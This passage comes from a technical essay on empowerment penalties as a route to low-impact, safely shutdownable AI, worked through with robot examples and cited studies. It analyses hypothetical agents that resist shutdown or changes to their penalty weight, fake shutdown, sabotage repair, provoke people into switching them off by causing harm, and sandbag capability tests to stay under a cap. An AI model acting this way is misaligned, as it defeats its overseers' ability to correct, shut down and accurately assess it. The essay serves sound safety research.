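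The obvious reply is to give the robot a quick and gentle way to switch off. If it can reach a button that works in one step, it gains nothing by falling. Conitzer also wants the agent to shut down "gracefully and quickly", and says that progress on specifying low impact would help, because designers could then tell the agent to press the button and do nothing else. *Shutdown utility function*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, also treats harmless shutdown as a special case of low impact. This is a problem for the empowerment penalty, because safe shutdown would then depend on the low impact that the penalty was meant to produce.

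### The incentive to prevent repair

Someone can restart a robot that has switched itself off without damage, so switching off may not be enough to minimise its empowerment. To reduce it further, the robot can damage itself beyond repair and interfere with the people who would repair it.

How much interference is worthwhile for the robot depends on what happens after the restart. If it could switch itself off again at once, each restart would add only one step in working order, so the robot would spend at most one step preventing it. But an owner who finds the robot switched off will probably disconnect the button before turning it back on, and this precaution makes sabotage more worthwhile. Suppose there is a 50% chance of this, and the robot would then have to stay in working order for 1,000 steps with nothing to earn. The expected penalty is $1{,}000\beta$, so the robot could spend up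 to 500 steps preventing the restart, perhaps by wiping its software or hiding the spare parts.

Arbital gives the extreme case of an agent that arranges for all the matter in the universe to be used to stop anyone from ever reactivating it. This requires something that acts after the agent is disabled.

Goldstein and Robinson reply that an agent has to do all of this before it shuts down. A fight with people might fail and leave it running, so simply shutting down is more reliable. The empowerment penalty partly supports this reply, since the robot is penalised for every step of preparation. The reply works well if a restart is unlikely or would be short, but it is much weaker for a machine that its owner expects to use for years.

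A designer could also stop counting the penalty as soon as the robot shuts down and treat any later restart as a new run. The robot would then have no reason to prevent repair. However, the designer would need a test for whether the robot has shut down, and the robot would have a reason to fake shutdown. It might pass the test by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave, which Gunter and colleagues call "playing dead". If the penalty keeps counting, faking shutdown doesn't avoid it, because a robot that can start acting again still has empowerment, but the robot then has a reason to prevent repair.

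### Pressure to weaken the penalty

An owner whose robot keeps breaking itself will probably lower $\beta$. In the earlier examples, a robot with steady work would survive at $\beta = 1.4$, but one with 20-step gaps between jobs would need a $\beta$ of about 0.2.

Lowering $\beta$ also makes the robot more willing to take on extra power. Suppose taking a bucket of water into the electronics room adds 1 bit to its empowerment and speeds up its work by 1 unit per step. At $\beta = 1.4$ it leaves the bucket outside, and at $\beta = 0.2$ it takes it in. So an owner who lowers $\beta$ far enough to get the robot through its idle periods also removes most of the protection.

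A robot that judges the future by its present $\beta$ also has a reason to resist an owner who wants to lower it. Goldstein and Robinson concede that a shutdown-seeking agent might similarly resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, because without the goal it would be less likely to shut down.

Conitzer worries about the same pressure on developers. After each shutdown, they could restart the agent in a slightly stronger inner sandbox, until it had dangerous abilities but still couldn't reach the button. He sketches a proof that his method would prevent dangerous systems, based on four assumptions: any dangerous set of abilities includes more than enough to escape the inner sandbox; developers test a system that can escape but isn't yet dangerous before they build anything stronger; that system presses the button immediately; and the developers then stop. He calls these assumptions "rather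 strong", and no change to the agent's objective could guarantee the last one, because it depends on the developers.

Goldstein and Robinson treat these failures as part of the method, because a shutdown lets designers "fail in a safe way", study what happened and improve the next version. That seems reasonable if the shutdown revealed a new ability. But if a robot destroyed itself because it briefly had nothing to do, designers learn little except that $\beta$ was too high for the amount of work available.

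### Getting people to press the switch

A robot that can't disable itself may still be able to get someone else to do it. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) restates a theorem by Thornley about when agents do this. An agent has a shutdown button that someone will press with probability $g$ if the agent doesn't interfere, but the agent can lower this probability to $f$ or raise it to $h$. According to the theorem, the agent reliably raises the probability if it prefers what it expects to happen if the button is pressed to what it expects otherwise, and reliably lowers it if it has the opposite preference.

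The theorem makes six assumptions about the agent. Its preferences between two options don't depend on what else is available, and they are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C). It prefers a higher chance of a better prospect. It doesn't care whether probability shifts between prospects it likes equally. It plans ahead by predicting its own later choices. It has no intrinsic preference about whether it has tampered with the button.

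An agent that plans ahead to maximise task reward minus an empowerment penalty meets all six, as long as both terms depend only on the states it passes through. It ranks every prospect by its expected total, and tampering with the button changes that total only through what happens next. If the agent expects a total of $P$ after a press and $U$ without one, raising the probability from $g$ to $h$ gains it

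$$(h-g)(P-U).$$

Suppose a robot with 2 bits of empowerment has ten steps left, no work to do and no way to disable itself. At $\beta = 1$, $U$ is −20 and $P$ is 0. Its owner switches it off with probability 0.1 if it behaves and 0.9 if it starts smashing furniture. Its expected total is therefore −18 if it behaves and −2 if it doesn't, so a penalty for smashing furniture deters it only if the penalty is more than 16 units. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) had already warned in *Corrigibility* that an agent with too high a reward for shutdown might deliberately cause harm to make its programmers press the button.

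Goldstein and Robinson answer that designers can make misbehaviour a slow route to shutdown, for instance by cutting a misbehaving system's computing power until it is barely running and too weak to manipulate anyone. This would be a poor deterrent under an empowerment penalty, because a robot that can barely act has almost no empowerment and so avoids nearly all of the penalty. Slowing the robot would deter it if the designer calculated empowerment from its body alone, since a slow controller wouldn't then reduce the penalty. But to keep the deterrent, the designer would have to leave the motors fully working even while the robot was smashing furniture.

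Soares and colleagues considered making the agent indifferent to shutdown by setting the reward for shutdown equal to what it could get by carrying on. In the example, this means penalising the robot 20 units for being switched off now, 18 for being switched off one step later, and so on. Goldstein and Robinson think it would be considerably harder to train an agent with such precise weights than one that simply seeks shutdown.

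Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) instead trained agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs. Thorstad objects that this forgoes useful work. In one of his examples, an agent can press a button that extends its run from two steps to five, giving it time to collect more coins. An ordinary agent presses the button, but a perfectly neutral one does so only half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring.

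### Being switched off and being broken

Thorstad accepts the theorem but disputes what it implies about shutdown requests. He compares an agent to his dog, which prefers to eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when asked. A person's request can be evidence that carrying on would be disastrous, so an agent that cares about what people want could prefer to shut down when asked, even if it would otherwise have carried on.

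The robot in the running example, by contrast, avoids or seeks the switch depending on how much reward it can still earn. A request doesn't change that unless the designer adds a term for requests, so if the robot is off when people want it off, that is largely luck.

*Human Control* (2023) models shutdown with separate variables for what the agent does beforehand, the person's request, the agent's decision to obey, whether the agent and any subagents have shut down, and how well things turn out for people. An empowerment penalty rewards shutdown regardless of whether a person requested it or the agent decided to obey.

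Gunter and colleagues list three conditions that a good agent meets under this approach: it always shuts down when asked, it makes sure that people ask whenever continuing would be worse for them than stopping, and its shutdown is never harmful. A robot disabled by a fall down the stairs meets the first condition only trivially, because it is already off when anyone asks, and it fails the third if it hurt someone when it fell.

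Soares and colleagues also want an agent to repair broken safety equipment, or at least report it. Arbital suggests an even better kind of shutdown, in which the agent safely abandons its plans and saves itself to disk with its log files intact. The owner could then find and fix the fault and restart the agent. An agent that minimises its empowerment has a reason to destroy the saved copy if a restart would add to its penalty.

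## Weights, caps and selective penalties

The penalties described so far apply to every bit of empowerment an agent has, so the agent always lowers its penalty by giving up the last one. A designer can reduce the penalty per bit, exempt some bits, or penalise only influence over certain parts of the world.

### Turning down the weight

As the running example showed, a smaller $\beta$ only delays the robot's self-destruction until after the job.

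*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* describes a designer who starts with a penalty so heavy that the AI does nothing, then gradually lowers it until the AI does something useful. According to the paper, this is unsafe because nobody knows how small the steps should be. The designer might take a million steps without seeing any change, then jump over the safe range with the next one. There may also be no safe range.

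The same paper recommends capping the task reward at a level the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty. A cap also helps when the penalty is on empowerment. If the total reward is at most $R$ and the robot can disable itself in one step, its best policy accumulates at most $R/\beta$ bits of empowerment after the first step, because otherwise it would do better to disable itself at once. With $R = 10$ and $\beta = 1$, the limit is 10 bits in total.

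Without an upper limit, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for almost any amount of power, because empowerment grows only with the logarithm of the number of outcomes. A factory that gives a robot 1,000 times as many outcomes adds about 10 bits of empowerment, and a robot rewarded for every paperclip could easily offset the resulting penalty of about $10\beta$ per step.

### Charging only above a cap

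A designer can also let the agent have $c$ bits for free and charge only for the rest:

$$\beta \max\bigl(0,\; E_n(s) - c\bigr).$$

The robot in the running example has 2 bits of empowerment when in working order. With $c = 2$ it incurs no penalty, so it does the job at any $\beta$ and gains nothing by destroying itself. With $c = 1$ the penalty is $\beta$ per step. The robot scores $10 - 10\beta$ if it does the job and carries on, $10 - 4\beta$ if it does the job and then destroys itself, and $-\beta$ if it destroys itself at once. It still destroys itself after the job, but it skips the job only if $\beta$ is above $10/3$ instead of $10/6$. Even with $c = 1.9$, destroying itself after the job would reduce its penalty by $0.6\beta$, so the cap has to be at least as high as the empowerment of a robot in normal working order.

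A cap can keep the useful part of the penalty. In the eleven-by-eleven room with $c = 2$, the corners and walls carry no penalty and the open floor carries $0.32\beta$ per step. The total penalty for the trip to the centre and back is $2.9\beta$ along the wall and $5.5\beta$ by the zigzag, so the robot still keeps to the wall. It makes the trip if $\beta$ is below about 3.45, compared with 0.93 without a cap. If the centre is an open shaft and the robot has no task, it now stays in its corner, because it would incur a penalty only by walking to the shaft.

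An agent that can give up abilities one at a time would stop once its empowerment was within the cap. Suppose the running robot has a fifth action that locks its wheels for good, and the job doesn't require it to move. It starts with 2.32 bits of empowerment. Once its wheels are locked, it can work, destroy itself or leave things as they are, which gives it 1.58 bits. With a cap of 1.6 bits, its best plan is to lock its wheels, do the job and stay intact, for a total of $10 - 0.72\beta$. With a cap of 1 bit, it would still destroy itself after the job, because being able to destroy itself helps to keep its empowerment above the cap.

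The cap doesn't determine which abilities the agent keeps. The software agent that can change any of 64 files could meet a cap of 2 bits by keeping access to three of them. It needs only one for its job, and the other two could be the payroll and the backups. An agent needs at least 1 bit to work, so any cap that lets it work also leaves room for the button that blacks out a million houses, which uses no more than 1 bit.

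### Indifference below the cap

When the penalty is zero, the robot scores 10 whether it carries on after the job or destroys itself. Small differences in reward then decide what it does. If it loses 0.01 units of reward per step for electricity, it destroys itself after the job, which saves 0.06 units. If it earns 0.01 units per step for staying intact, it carries on, but it also has a slight reason to avoid its off switch.

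Without a cap, a small penalty for damage prevented self-destruction only if $\beta$ was low enough. With a cap of 2 bits, a penalty of 0.1 units is enough at any $\beta$, because it outweighs the electricity saving. The robot could still switch itself off without damage to save electricity, which is probably what its owner wants from an idle machine.

### Floors and time limits

A designer could also penalise the agent for having too little empowerment. *Empowerment-Guided Safety for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* proposes penalising moves into low-empowerment states, because a robot is unlikely to recover from them. The designer can combine this with a cap by applying a penalty of $\alpha$ for each bit below a floor and $\beta$ for each bit above the cap.

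With a floor of 1 bit and a cap of 2 bits, the working robot incurs no penalty and the destroyed one incurs a penalty of $\alpha$ per step, so the robot stays intact. If the floor and the cap are both 1 bit, the working robot incurs a penalty of $\beta$ per step and stays intact only if $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$.

But the floor, like a bonus for staying in working order, gives the robot a reason to resist being switched off. At $\alpha = 1$, it loses 7 units if it is shut down straight after the job. Maximising empowerment gives an agent a similar reason to interfere with its surroundings, and *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) says it is unclear how to define an empowerment-based measure that avoids this. A floor limits the problem to events that would take the agent below it, including shutdown.

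The penalty can also end when the job does. This removes the reason for self-destruction after the job, but the robot can then pick up buckets and keys without penalty. It also has a reason to make the job look finished. If the penalty ends after a fixed time instead, the robot can wait outside the electronics room until then and take the bucket in without penalty.

| Version of the penalty | Do the job, then carry on | Do the job, then self-destruct | Self-destruct at once |
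|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 10 − 20β | 10 − 8β | −2β |
| Cap of 1 bit | 10 − 10β | 10 − 4β | −β |
| Cap of 2 bits | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Cap of 2 bits, floor of 1 bit | 10 | 10 − 6α | −9α |
| Cap and floor of 1 bit | 10 − 10β | 10 − 4β − 6α | −β − 9α |
| No cap, penalty ends with the job | 10 − 6β | 10 − 6β | −2β |

### Hard limits

Under a capped penalty, the agent can still gain more empowerment if the task reward outweighs the penalty. A hard limit prevents this by forbidding any plan that takes the agent above $c$ bits of empowerment. But if the limit is below the empowerment a robot gets from its body alone, the robot can comply only by disabling itself as soon as possible.

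Amodei and colleagues mention giving an agent a limited "budget" of impact. A budget of empowerment for the whole run would limit how long the agent could keep working. If the budget is 12 bits and the robot uses 2 bits per step while it works, it can begin six steps in working order but must destroy itself by the end of the sixth to stay within the budget.

Restricting what the agent can do from outside is safer than scoring it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* bounds empowerment over $T$ steps at $T\log_2|\mathcal{A}|$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of available actions. An agent limited to 16 approved commands therefore has at most 4 bits of empowerment per step. This limit requires no estimation, and the agent gains nothing by disabling itself because its objective contains no penalty. However, one of the commands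 could still be the button, and if another runs any script the agent writes, every possible script counts as a separate action.

Scarce resources limit empowerment in a similar way. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines "feasible empowerment", which counts only the action sequences that an agent can complete with its starting resources. On the open grid with a look-ahead of 5, a robot with enough battery for two moves can reach 13 cells instead of 61, so its empowerment is 3.70 bits instead of 5.93.

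A designer could also narrow the connection between the agent and the world. Csaky proves that if information flowing in and influence flowing out both pass through one finite interface, they share its capacity. Narrowing the interface therefore limits both the agent's influence and what it can learn, and an agent that knows little may do damage by mistake. With a separate channel for each direction, the designer could narrow only the outgoing one.

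### Sparing what the task needs

In 2017, the safety researcher Victoria Krakovna suggested a more selective penalty, a "sparse empowerment constraint", which penalises influence over most features of the outcome but not over those the task needs. She expected that minimising empowerment would interfere with the agent's task, since people want the agent to have large effects on whatever the task is about. She also did not want the agent to cancel those effects in strange ways to keep its overall impact low.

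To write this as a formula, let $f$ be a function that takes the full state and keeps only the variables the designer wants to charge for. The penalty then uses

$$E_f(s) = \max_{p(a)} I\bigl(A; f(S')\bigr).$$

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* defines empowerment in this general form and calls $f$ an "output lens". Since $f(S')$ depends only on the state, $E_f$ can't exceed state empowerment.

The robot in the running example shows how much a designer may have to exempt from the penalty. Suppose the state records the robot's position, its progress on the job and whether it is wrecked. If the designer exempts only progress, the robot still has 2 bits of empowerment, because it can end up further left, further right, in the same place or wrecked. Exempting position as well leaves 1 bit, because the robot can still choose whether it ends up wrecked, and it still gains by wrecking itself after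 the job. The penalty disappears only if the designer also exempts the robot's condition.

If a vase is within the robot's reach and the penalty covers only influence over the vase, the robot has 1 bit of influence until the vase breaks. Its best plan is to break the vase at once, do the job and carry on, which gives $10 - \beta$. The selective penalty stops the robot from destroying itself but gives it a reason to destroy the vase.

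The selective penalty does better on the control panel with 100 songs and a button that blacks out a million houses. If the job needs the songs and the designer exempts them, the button adds a full bit to the penalised empowerment, so the penalty for keeping it for 100 steps is $100\beta$ instead of $1.4\beta$.

Effects that spread from spared variables to charged ones cause another problem. Suppose a robot's job is to cure a patient, who will go back to work if cured. If the designer spares the patient's health but not their employment, the robot can influence whether they work, so it has a reason to cure them and then keep them at home. The designer could instead measure only the influence that remains once the spared variables are known:

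$$\max_{p(a)} I(A; Y \mid Z),$$

where $Y$ stands for the charged variables and $Z$ for the spared ones. Someone who knows that the patient is cured learns nothing more about their employment from the robot's actions, so the penalty is zero.

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* uses the same kind of conditioning to exempt an AI's output message from its impact penalty, but warns that this does not make the message itself safe. Similarly, if the designer of a floor-washing robot exempts the wetness of the floor from the penalty, the robot is not penalised for flooding it.

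Conditioning can also penalise a robot for influence it doesn't have. Suppose the robot calls heads or tails before a fair coin toss, and the designer exempts whether the call was right from the penalty. Anyone who knows whether the call was right can work out from the call how the coin landed. The formula therefore counts 1 bit of influence over the coin, which the robot can't affect.

Someone has to choose which variables to penalise. Exempting a few and penalising the rest avoids having to list every harm, but the remaining variables still have to be defined. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and colleagues use a whitelist in their scheme for avoiding side effects.

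*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* suggests describing the world with millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The hope is that an AI couldn't gain much power without disturbing some of them. The designer still has to leave out quantities tied too closely to the AI's operation, such as its own electricity use.

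*AI Safety Gridworlds* instead chooses what to penalise by the kind of effect. Its "destructive" component of empowerment is the information that the agent's actions carry about the difference in information, or "value", between the present state and a future one. Being able to move a chair might then add nothing to the penalty, while being able to break a vase would add 1 bit. But being able to leave a million houses dark would still add only 1 bit, the same as the vase.

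### Estimating empowerment from behaviour

Capping an agent's empowerment requires an estimate of it, unless the designer can enforce the cap by limiting the agent's actions. Nobody can list all the possible outcomes for language models that browse websites or use tools. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) presents a method for estimating empowerment from records of what the agents did.

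The method takes an observation, the action that followed and an observation from a random number of steps later. A language model turns each of these texts into a list of numbers. Song and colleagues train two scoring functions to pick out the true later observation from a batch of others. One uses only the earlier observation, and the other also uses the action. The average difference between their scores estimates how much the action helps predict what happens later.

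The first tests used text versions of a grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where empowerment could also be calculated directly. The rank correlation between the estimated and calculated values was 0.80 to 0.94. Simply asking a language model to rate empowerment from a detailed definition gave values 10 to 25 times too high.

They then tested four models on WebArena, which consists of working copies of websites. In three of its four domains, models with higher estimates also tended to earn more task reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The shopping domain showed no clear relationship, perhaps because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices. Across all 16 combinations of model and domain, the correlation was only 0.39. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, it was 0.71, but based on only six data points.

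The method also detected a gain in access that nobody had labelled. When agents had to find a password and log in to a shop's administration page, entering valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, while invalid attempts scored −0.094. These scores could be useful for monitoring, but they would make a poor penalty as they stand, because the negative scores, which are estimation errors, would reward an agent for entering wrong passwords.

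For a cap, the bigger problem is that the method measures realised influence, not empowerment. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this kind of mutual information "on-policy empowerment" and notes that a policy can be trained both to approach the capacity and to visit states where the capacity is high. A minimiser could instead lower its score by leaving its abilities unused. In the grid experiments, removing the instruction to reason step by step cut the estimate from 0.19 bits to 0.01, though the agent could still make all the same moves. A model could therefore stay under a cap by behaving clumsily during a test and keep its abilities for later.

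A safe cap also needs an estimate that is never too low, but this one can be too high or too low. In one comparison, it gave 0.149 bits on the grid, where the direct calculation gave 0.134, and 0.223 bits on the Tower of Hanoi, where the direct calculation gave 0.295.

High estimates don't always mean useful control either. One model left the test copy of Reddit for outside websites in about 40% of its runs, which raised its empowerment estimate even though it was failing its tasks. In τ-bench's retail domain, smaller models got higher estimates because they made up varied invalid tool calls and received varied error messages. Song and colleagues warn that optimising for empowerment can encourage "metric gaming or unsafe exploration", and recommend using the measure alongside task success and explicit safety checks. Agents that try to lower the estimate could game it too.

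### Training with a penalty on power

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with a penalty on the power their teammates had over them, not on their own empowerment. They define this power as the amount by which a teammate could lower an agent's expected reward by acting against it for one step. Each agent maximises its task reward minus $\lambda$ times this power.

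Li and Dennis prove that their objective is equivalent to playing a version of the game in which an adversary may take over a teammate for one step, with probability $\lambda$. In a small game, one action gives a reward of 3, which the other player can reduce to 0, and another gives 2 whatever happens. The risky action is worth $3 - 3\lambda$ and the safe one 2, so the agent chooses the safe action if $\lambda$ is above $1/3$.

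Li and Dennis also trained pairs of agents on a cooking game. The agents can make nine soups if one of them uses a shared pot near both, but the other can spoil a soup there with a wrong ingredient. If each uses a more distant private pot, they make eight. In a second version, a wrong ingredient in the shared pot causes an explosion and a loss of 100,000 units. Li and Dennis used $\lambda = 0.25$ for the soups and $\lambda = 0.0001$ for the explosions. They compared the direct penalty with training in which a teammate occasionally turned hostile.

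| Game and training | Task reward | Power over agent 0 | Power over agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soups, task reward only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| Soups, hostile teammate | 94.2 | 118 | 71 |
| Soups, direct penalty | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |
| Explosions, task reward only | 104.7 | 139,950 | 242,364 |
| Explosions, hostile teammate | 105.0 | 297,351 | 78,370 |
| Explosions, direct penalty | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |

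The direct penalty reduced power by about 60% in the soup game and by more than 99.9% in the explosion game. It lowered the task reward by about a tenth in both games. These are averages of five runs, and the large figures for explosions varied enormously between runs. Training with a hostile teammate did not remove the risk of explosions, probably because at this value of $\lambda$ the teammate turned hostile in only about one game in a hundred.

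Measuring power in units of reward takes the size of a harm into account. A teammate in a cooking game who can add a wrong ingredient has the same number of outcomes to choose from whether the result is a bad soup or an explosion, so its empowerment is the same in both versions of the game. Li and Dennis's reward-based measure was hundreds of times higher for the explosion, but it covers only harms that the reward already includes.

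Li and Dennis also tried a variant of the direct penalty that ran so slowly that the agents never learned to cook. These agents earned no reward, and the power over them was zero because they had no reward for a teammate to take away. At $\lambda = 0.25$ they scored far below the successful agents, which got about 73 and 75 after the penalty. If $\lambda$ were above about 1.2, agents that cooked nothing would outscore the successful ones.

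## Penalising change from a baseline

A cap prevents self-destruction only if it is at least as high as the robot's empowerment in normal working order, so the designer has to know that figure in advance. A relative penalty gets it from a comparison instead. It charges for the difference between the agent's empowerment in its present state $s_t$ and its empowerment in a baseline state $s'_t$:

$$\beta\, d\bigl(E_n(s_t),\, E_n(s'_t)\bigr).$$

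The designer has to choose both the baseline and the difference function $d$. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* introduced this division between the two choices for impact penalties in general. Most of the evidence about baselines comes from measures other than empowerment.

### Baselines and difference functions

The simplest baseline is the starting state, which stays the same for the whole run. The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in had the agent done nothing since the start. It can change over time, because clocks tick and people move around whatever the agent does. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have followed from the actual previous state had the agent done nothing at the latest step.

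An increase-only penalty uses $\max(0,\, E_n(s_t) - E_n(s'_t))$, so it is zero for losses of empowerment. A decrease-only penalty is zero for gains. An absolute penalty uses $|E_n(s_t) - E_n(s'_t)|$, which counts both.

The robot in the running example has 2 bits of empowerment while it is intact and none after it destroys itself. It has ten steps to do a three-step job worth 10 units. Suppose "doing nothing" means that the robot receives no command. This isn't one of its four actions, and it leaves the robot intact.

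| Penalty | Do the job, then carry on | Do the job, then self-destruct | Self-destruct at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain empowerment | 10 − 20β | 10 − 8β | −2β |
| Increase-only, any baseline | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Absolute, starting state or inaction | 10 | 10 − 12β | −18β |
| Absolute, stepwise inaction | 10 | 10 − 2β | −2β |

With an absolute penalty, the robot does best to stay intact after the job at any positive $\beta$. Under the starting-state and inaction baselines, it is penalised $2\beta$ for every step it begins wrecked. Under the stepwise form it is penalised $2\beta$ only once, because from then on doing nothing would also leave it wrecked. A single penalty is a weaker deterrent. If the robot loses 0.01 units per step to electricity while it stays on, it still gains by destroying itself when more than $200\beta$ steps remain.

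The increase-only scores are the same as those under a cap of 2 bits. When the baseline is the starting state, an increase-only penalty is a cap at the robot's initial empowerment, a decrease-only penalty is a floor at that level, and an absolute penalty is both. Penalties with this baseline therefore differ from ordinary caps and floors only in setting the level automatically. The absolute penalty also has the floor's main fault of giving the robot a reason to resist being switched off.

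### When someone comes to switch the robot off

Suppose a person will come to switch the robot off straight after the job, whatever the robot does. The robot can't restart itself, so it has 0 bits of empowerment while it is off. If it rolls out of reach, it keeps its 2 bits.

If the agent is penalised for absolute change from the starting state, the penalty is 2 bits per step for allowing the shutdown and zero for resisting. Over the seven remaining steps, the robot would lose $14\beta$ by cooperating. With the inaction baseline, the two penalties swap, because a robot that had done nothing would now be off. If only increases from the starting state are penalised, both penalties are zero, so they don't affect whether the robot resists.

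The table gives the penalty in bits for all nine combinations. The penalty applies to the robot at every step, except under the stepwise baseline, where it applies only once.

| Baseline | Difference | Destroys itself with nobody coming | Allows shutdown | Resists shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Increase-only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Starting state | Decrease-only | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Starting state | Absolute | 2 | 2 | 0 |
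| Inaction | Increase-only | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Inaction | Decrease-only | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Inaction | Absolute | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Stepwise inaction | Increase-only | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Stepwise inaction | Decrease-only | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction | Absolute | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Turner and colleagues want an agent that accepts shutdown but has no reason to shut itself down. Only a penalty on absolute change from an inaction or stepwise inaction baseline gives an agent both properties.

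The penalty for resisting may still be too small. If the person comes before the first step, the robot gets 0 by cooperating. Under the inaction baseline, it could instead resist, do the job and then destroy itself, for a total of $10 - 8\beta$ (ignoring any time it needs to get away), so it resists if $\beta$ is below 1.25. This total is the same as under the plain penalty, because the robot is switched off in the baseline and its empowerment there is zero. Under the stepwise form, the robot resists, does the job and carries on for a total of $10 - 2\beta$, so $\beta$ would have to be above 5 to stop it.

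The inaction baseline has a worse problem when the shutdown is a response to something the robot did. Suppose the person comes because the robot is smashing furniture. If the robot had done nothing since the start, nobody would have come, so the baseline robot is still running, with 2 bits of empowerment. The penalty is therefore 2 bits per step for allowing the shutdown and zero for resisting it, as with the starting-state baseline. Designers presumably care about this case most. The stepwise baseline avoids this problem because, by the time the person reaches for the switch, doing nothing leads to the robot being off.

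But a robot can avoid the penalty by acting before the person arrives. If it glues the switch in place two steps early, its empowerment immediately afterwards is 2 bits, the same as if it had done nothing for that one step, so the penalty is zero. When the person presses the switch, doing nothing no longer leads to shutdown, so there is no penalty then either.

The usual fix is an inaction rollout. The agent uses a model of the world to predict what would happen if it took the action and then did nothing for several steps, and compares this with doing nothing throughout. The robot is still running at the end of the rollout that starts with gluing the switch, but is off at the end of the other, so the 2-bit penalty returns. This works only if the model predicts the person's arrival and the rollout is long enough to include it.

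A robot on a slope might have to brake at every step to avoid rolling into a shaft. Under the stepwise baseline with absolute change, it incurs a penalty of $2\beta$ each time it brakes, because doing nothing would wreck it, and no penalty for letting itself fall. It again has a reason to destroy itself after the job. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* gives a related example of an agent driving on a winding road, where the default outcome is always a crash, so a penalty for side effects wouldn't count coffee spilled in the car. Following the road would be a better default, but such a default is hard to define without knowing the task.

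### A world in which nobody switched the agent on

Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein chose a different kind of inaction for *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. They compare the actual world with one in which the AI never came on at all. The signal that starts the AI passes along a wire through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let $X$ be the event that the signal gets through and $\neg X$ the event that it doesn't. The AI then maximises

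$$U = u - \mu R,$$

where $u$ is its task, $R$ measures how far the world given $X$ differs from the world given $\neg X$, and $\mu$ is a weight.

A baseline in which the agent is never switched on would not be useful for empowerment. The agent has no empowerment in that baseline, so an absolute or increase-only penalty would penalise every bit of empowerment, as the plain penalty does. Armstrong and Levinstein avoid this problem because they compare the worlds rather than the agent's abilities.

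Their main version describes each possible world $w$ by the values $V_w$ of a very long list of varied quantities, and uses the largest difference in probability:

$$R = \max_w \bigl|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\bigr|.$$

Probabilities matter here because small actions can have large, unpredictable consequences. In one example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who gets apricots instead of biscuits and as a result swings a very close election. If nobody could have foreseen which way the breakfast would push the vote, each result is about as likely with the AI as without it, and $R$ stays low.

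The comparison also has to account for what people do when the AI doesn't start. They would probably try again, so the baseline world would soon contain the AI too. People may also behave differently just because they can see that the AI is running, so Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sealing it in a box to hide whether it is on.

A second version tests whether knowing $X$ makes much difference to the expected value of any utility function in a large set. This is close to the idea behind AUP, but AUP measures how well the agent could pursue each utility function rather than what value the function is expected to have.

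### Interference and offsetting

A starting-state baseline penalises the agent for changes it didn't cause. Suppose a cleaner leaves a bucket of water in the electronics room while a robot is working there, and the bucket adds 1 bit to the robot's empowerment. With an absolute or increase-only penalty, the robot is penalised $\beta$ per step until it gets rid of the bucket. With the inaction baseline it isn't penalised, because the bucket would have been there anyway.

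Safety researchers call the first behaviour interference, and their standard test for it is a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. In the gridworld from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, a belt carries a dish of sushi to a person who will eat it. The agent has to reach a goal square, and knocking the sushi off the belt doesn't change how fast it can get there. Agents that tried to preserve what was possible in the starting state knocked the sushi off, because eating it is irreversible. Agents with an inaction or stepwise baseline left it alone.

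The inaction baseline has a different problem, called offsetting. In another test, a vase travels along the belt and will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for the rest of the run. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. The stepwise baseline penalises the rescue only once, when it happens, so the agent gains nothing by undoing it.

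In their 2020 paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna and colleagues nevertheless recommend comparing with inaction from the start. Their example is an agent whose task requires it to open a door and leave a house. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. A stepwise penalty with rollouts penalises the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the rollout includes the wind knocking the vase over. Once the agent is outside, the broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door does not reduce its penalty. In the inaction baseline the vase is still whole, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

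Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both bring the world closer to how it would have been without the agent. People want the agent to close the door but not to put the vase back, and comparison with the baseline alone can't distinguish the two acts.

### Swapping one option for another

Whatever the baseline, empowerment doesn't reflect which options the agent has. Krakovna and colleagues raise this objection in both papers. In the 2020 version, an agent replaces the sushi on the conveyor belt with a vase. Its empowerment could stay the same, and the agent would then receive no penalty for breaking the vase.

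For example, suppose an agent in a deterministic world can bring about outcomes a, b, c and d, which gives it 2 bits of empowerment. It then destroys whatever made d possible and acquires the means to bring about e. It still has 2 bits, so every difference function gives zero, even with a perfect baseline.

An agent could also use a swap to avoid the penalty. A robot that picks up a bucket and gains 1 bit could jam enough drawers to lose 1 bit, and so return to its baseline value. An absolute penalty would therefore give it a reason to damage the room. On the control panel with 100 songs and a button that blacks out a million houses, an agent that started without the button could connect it and delete one song. It would then have as many outcomes as before and incur no penalty.

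### Relative reachability

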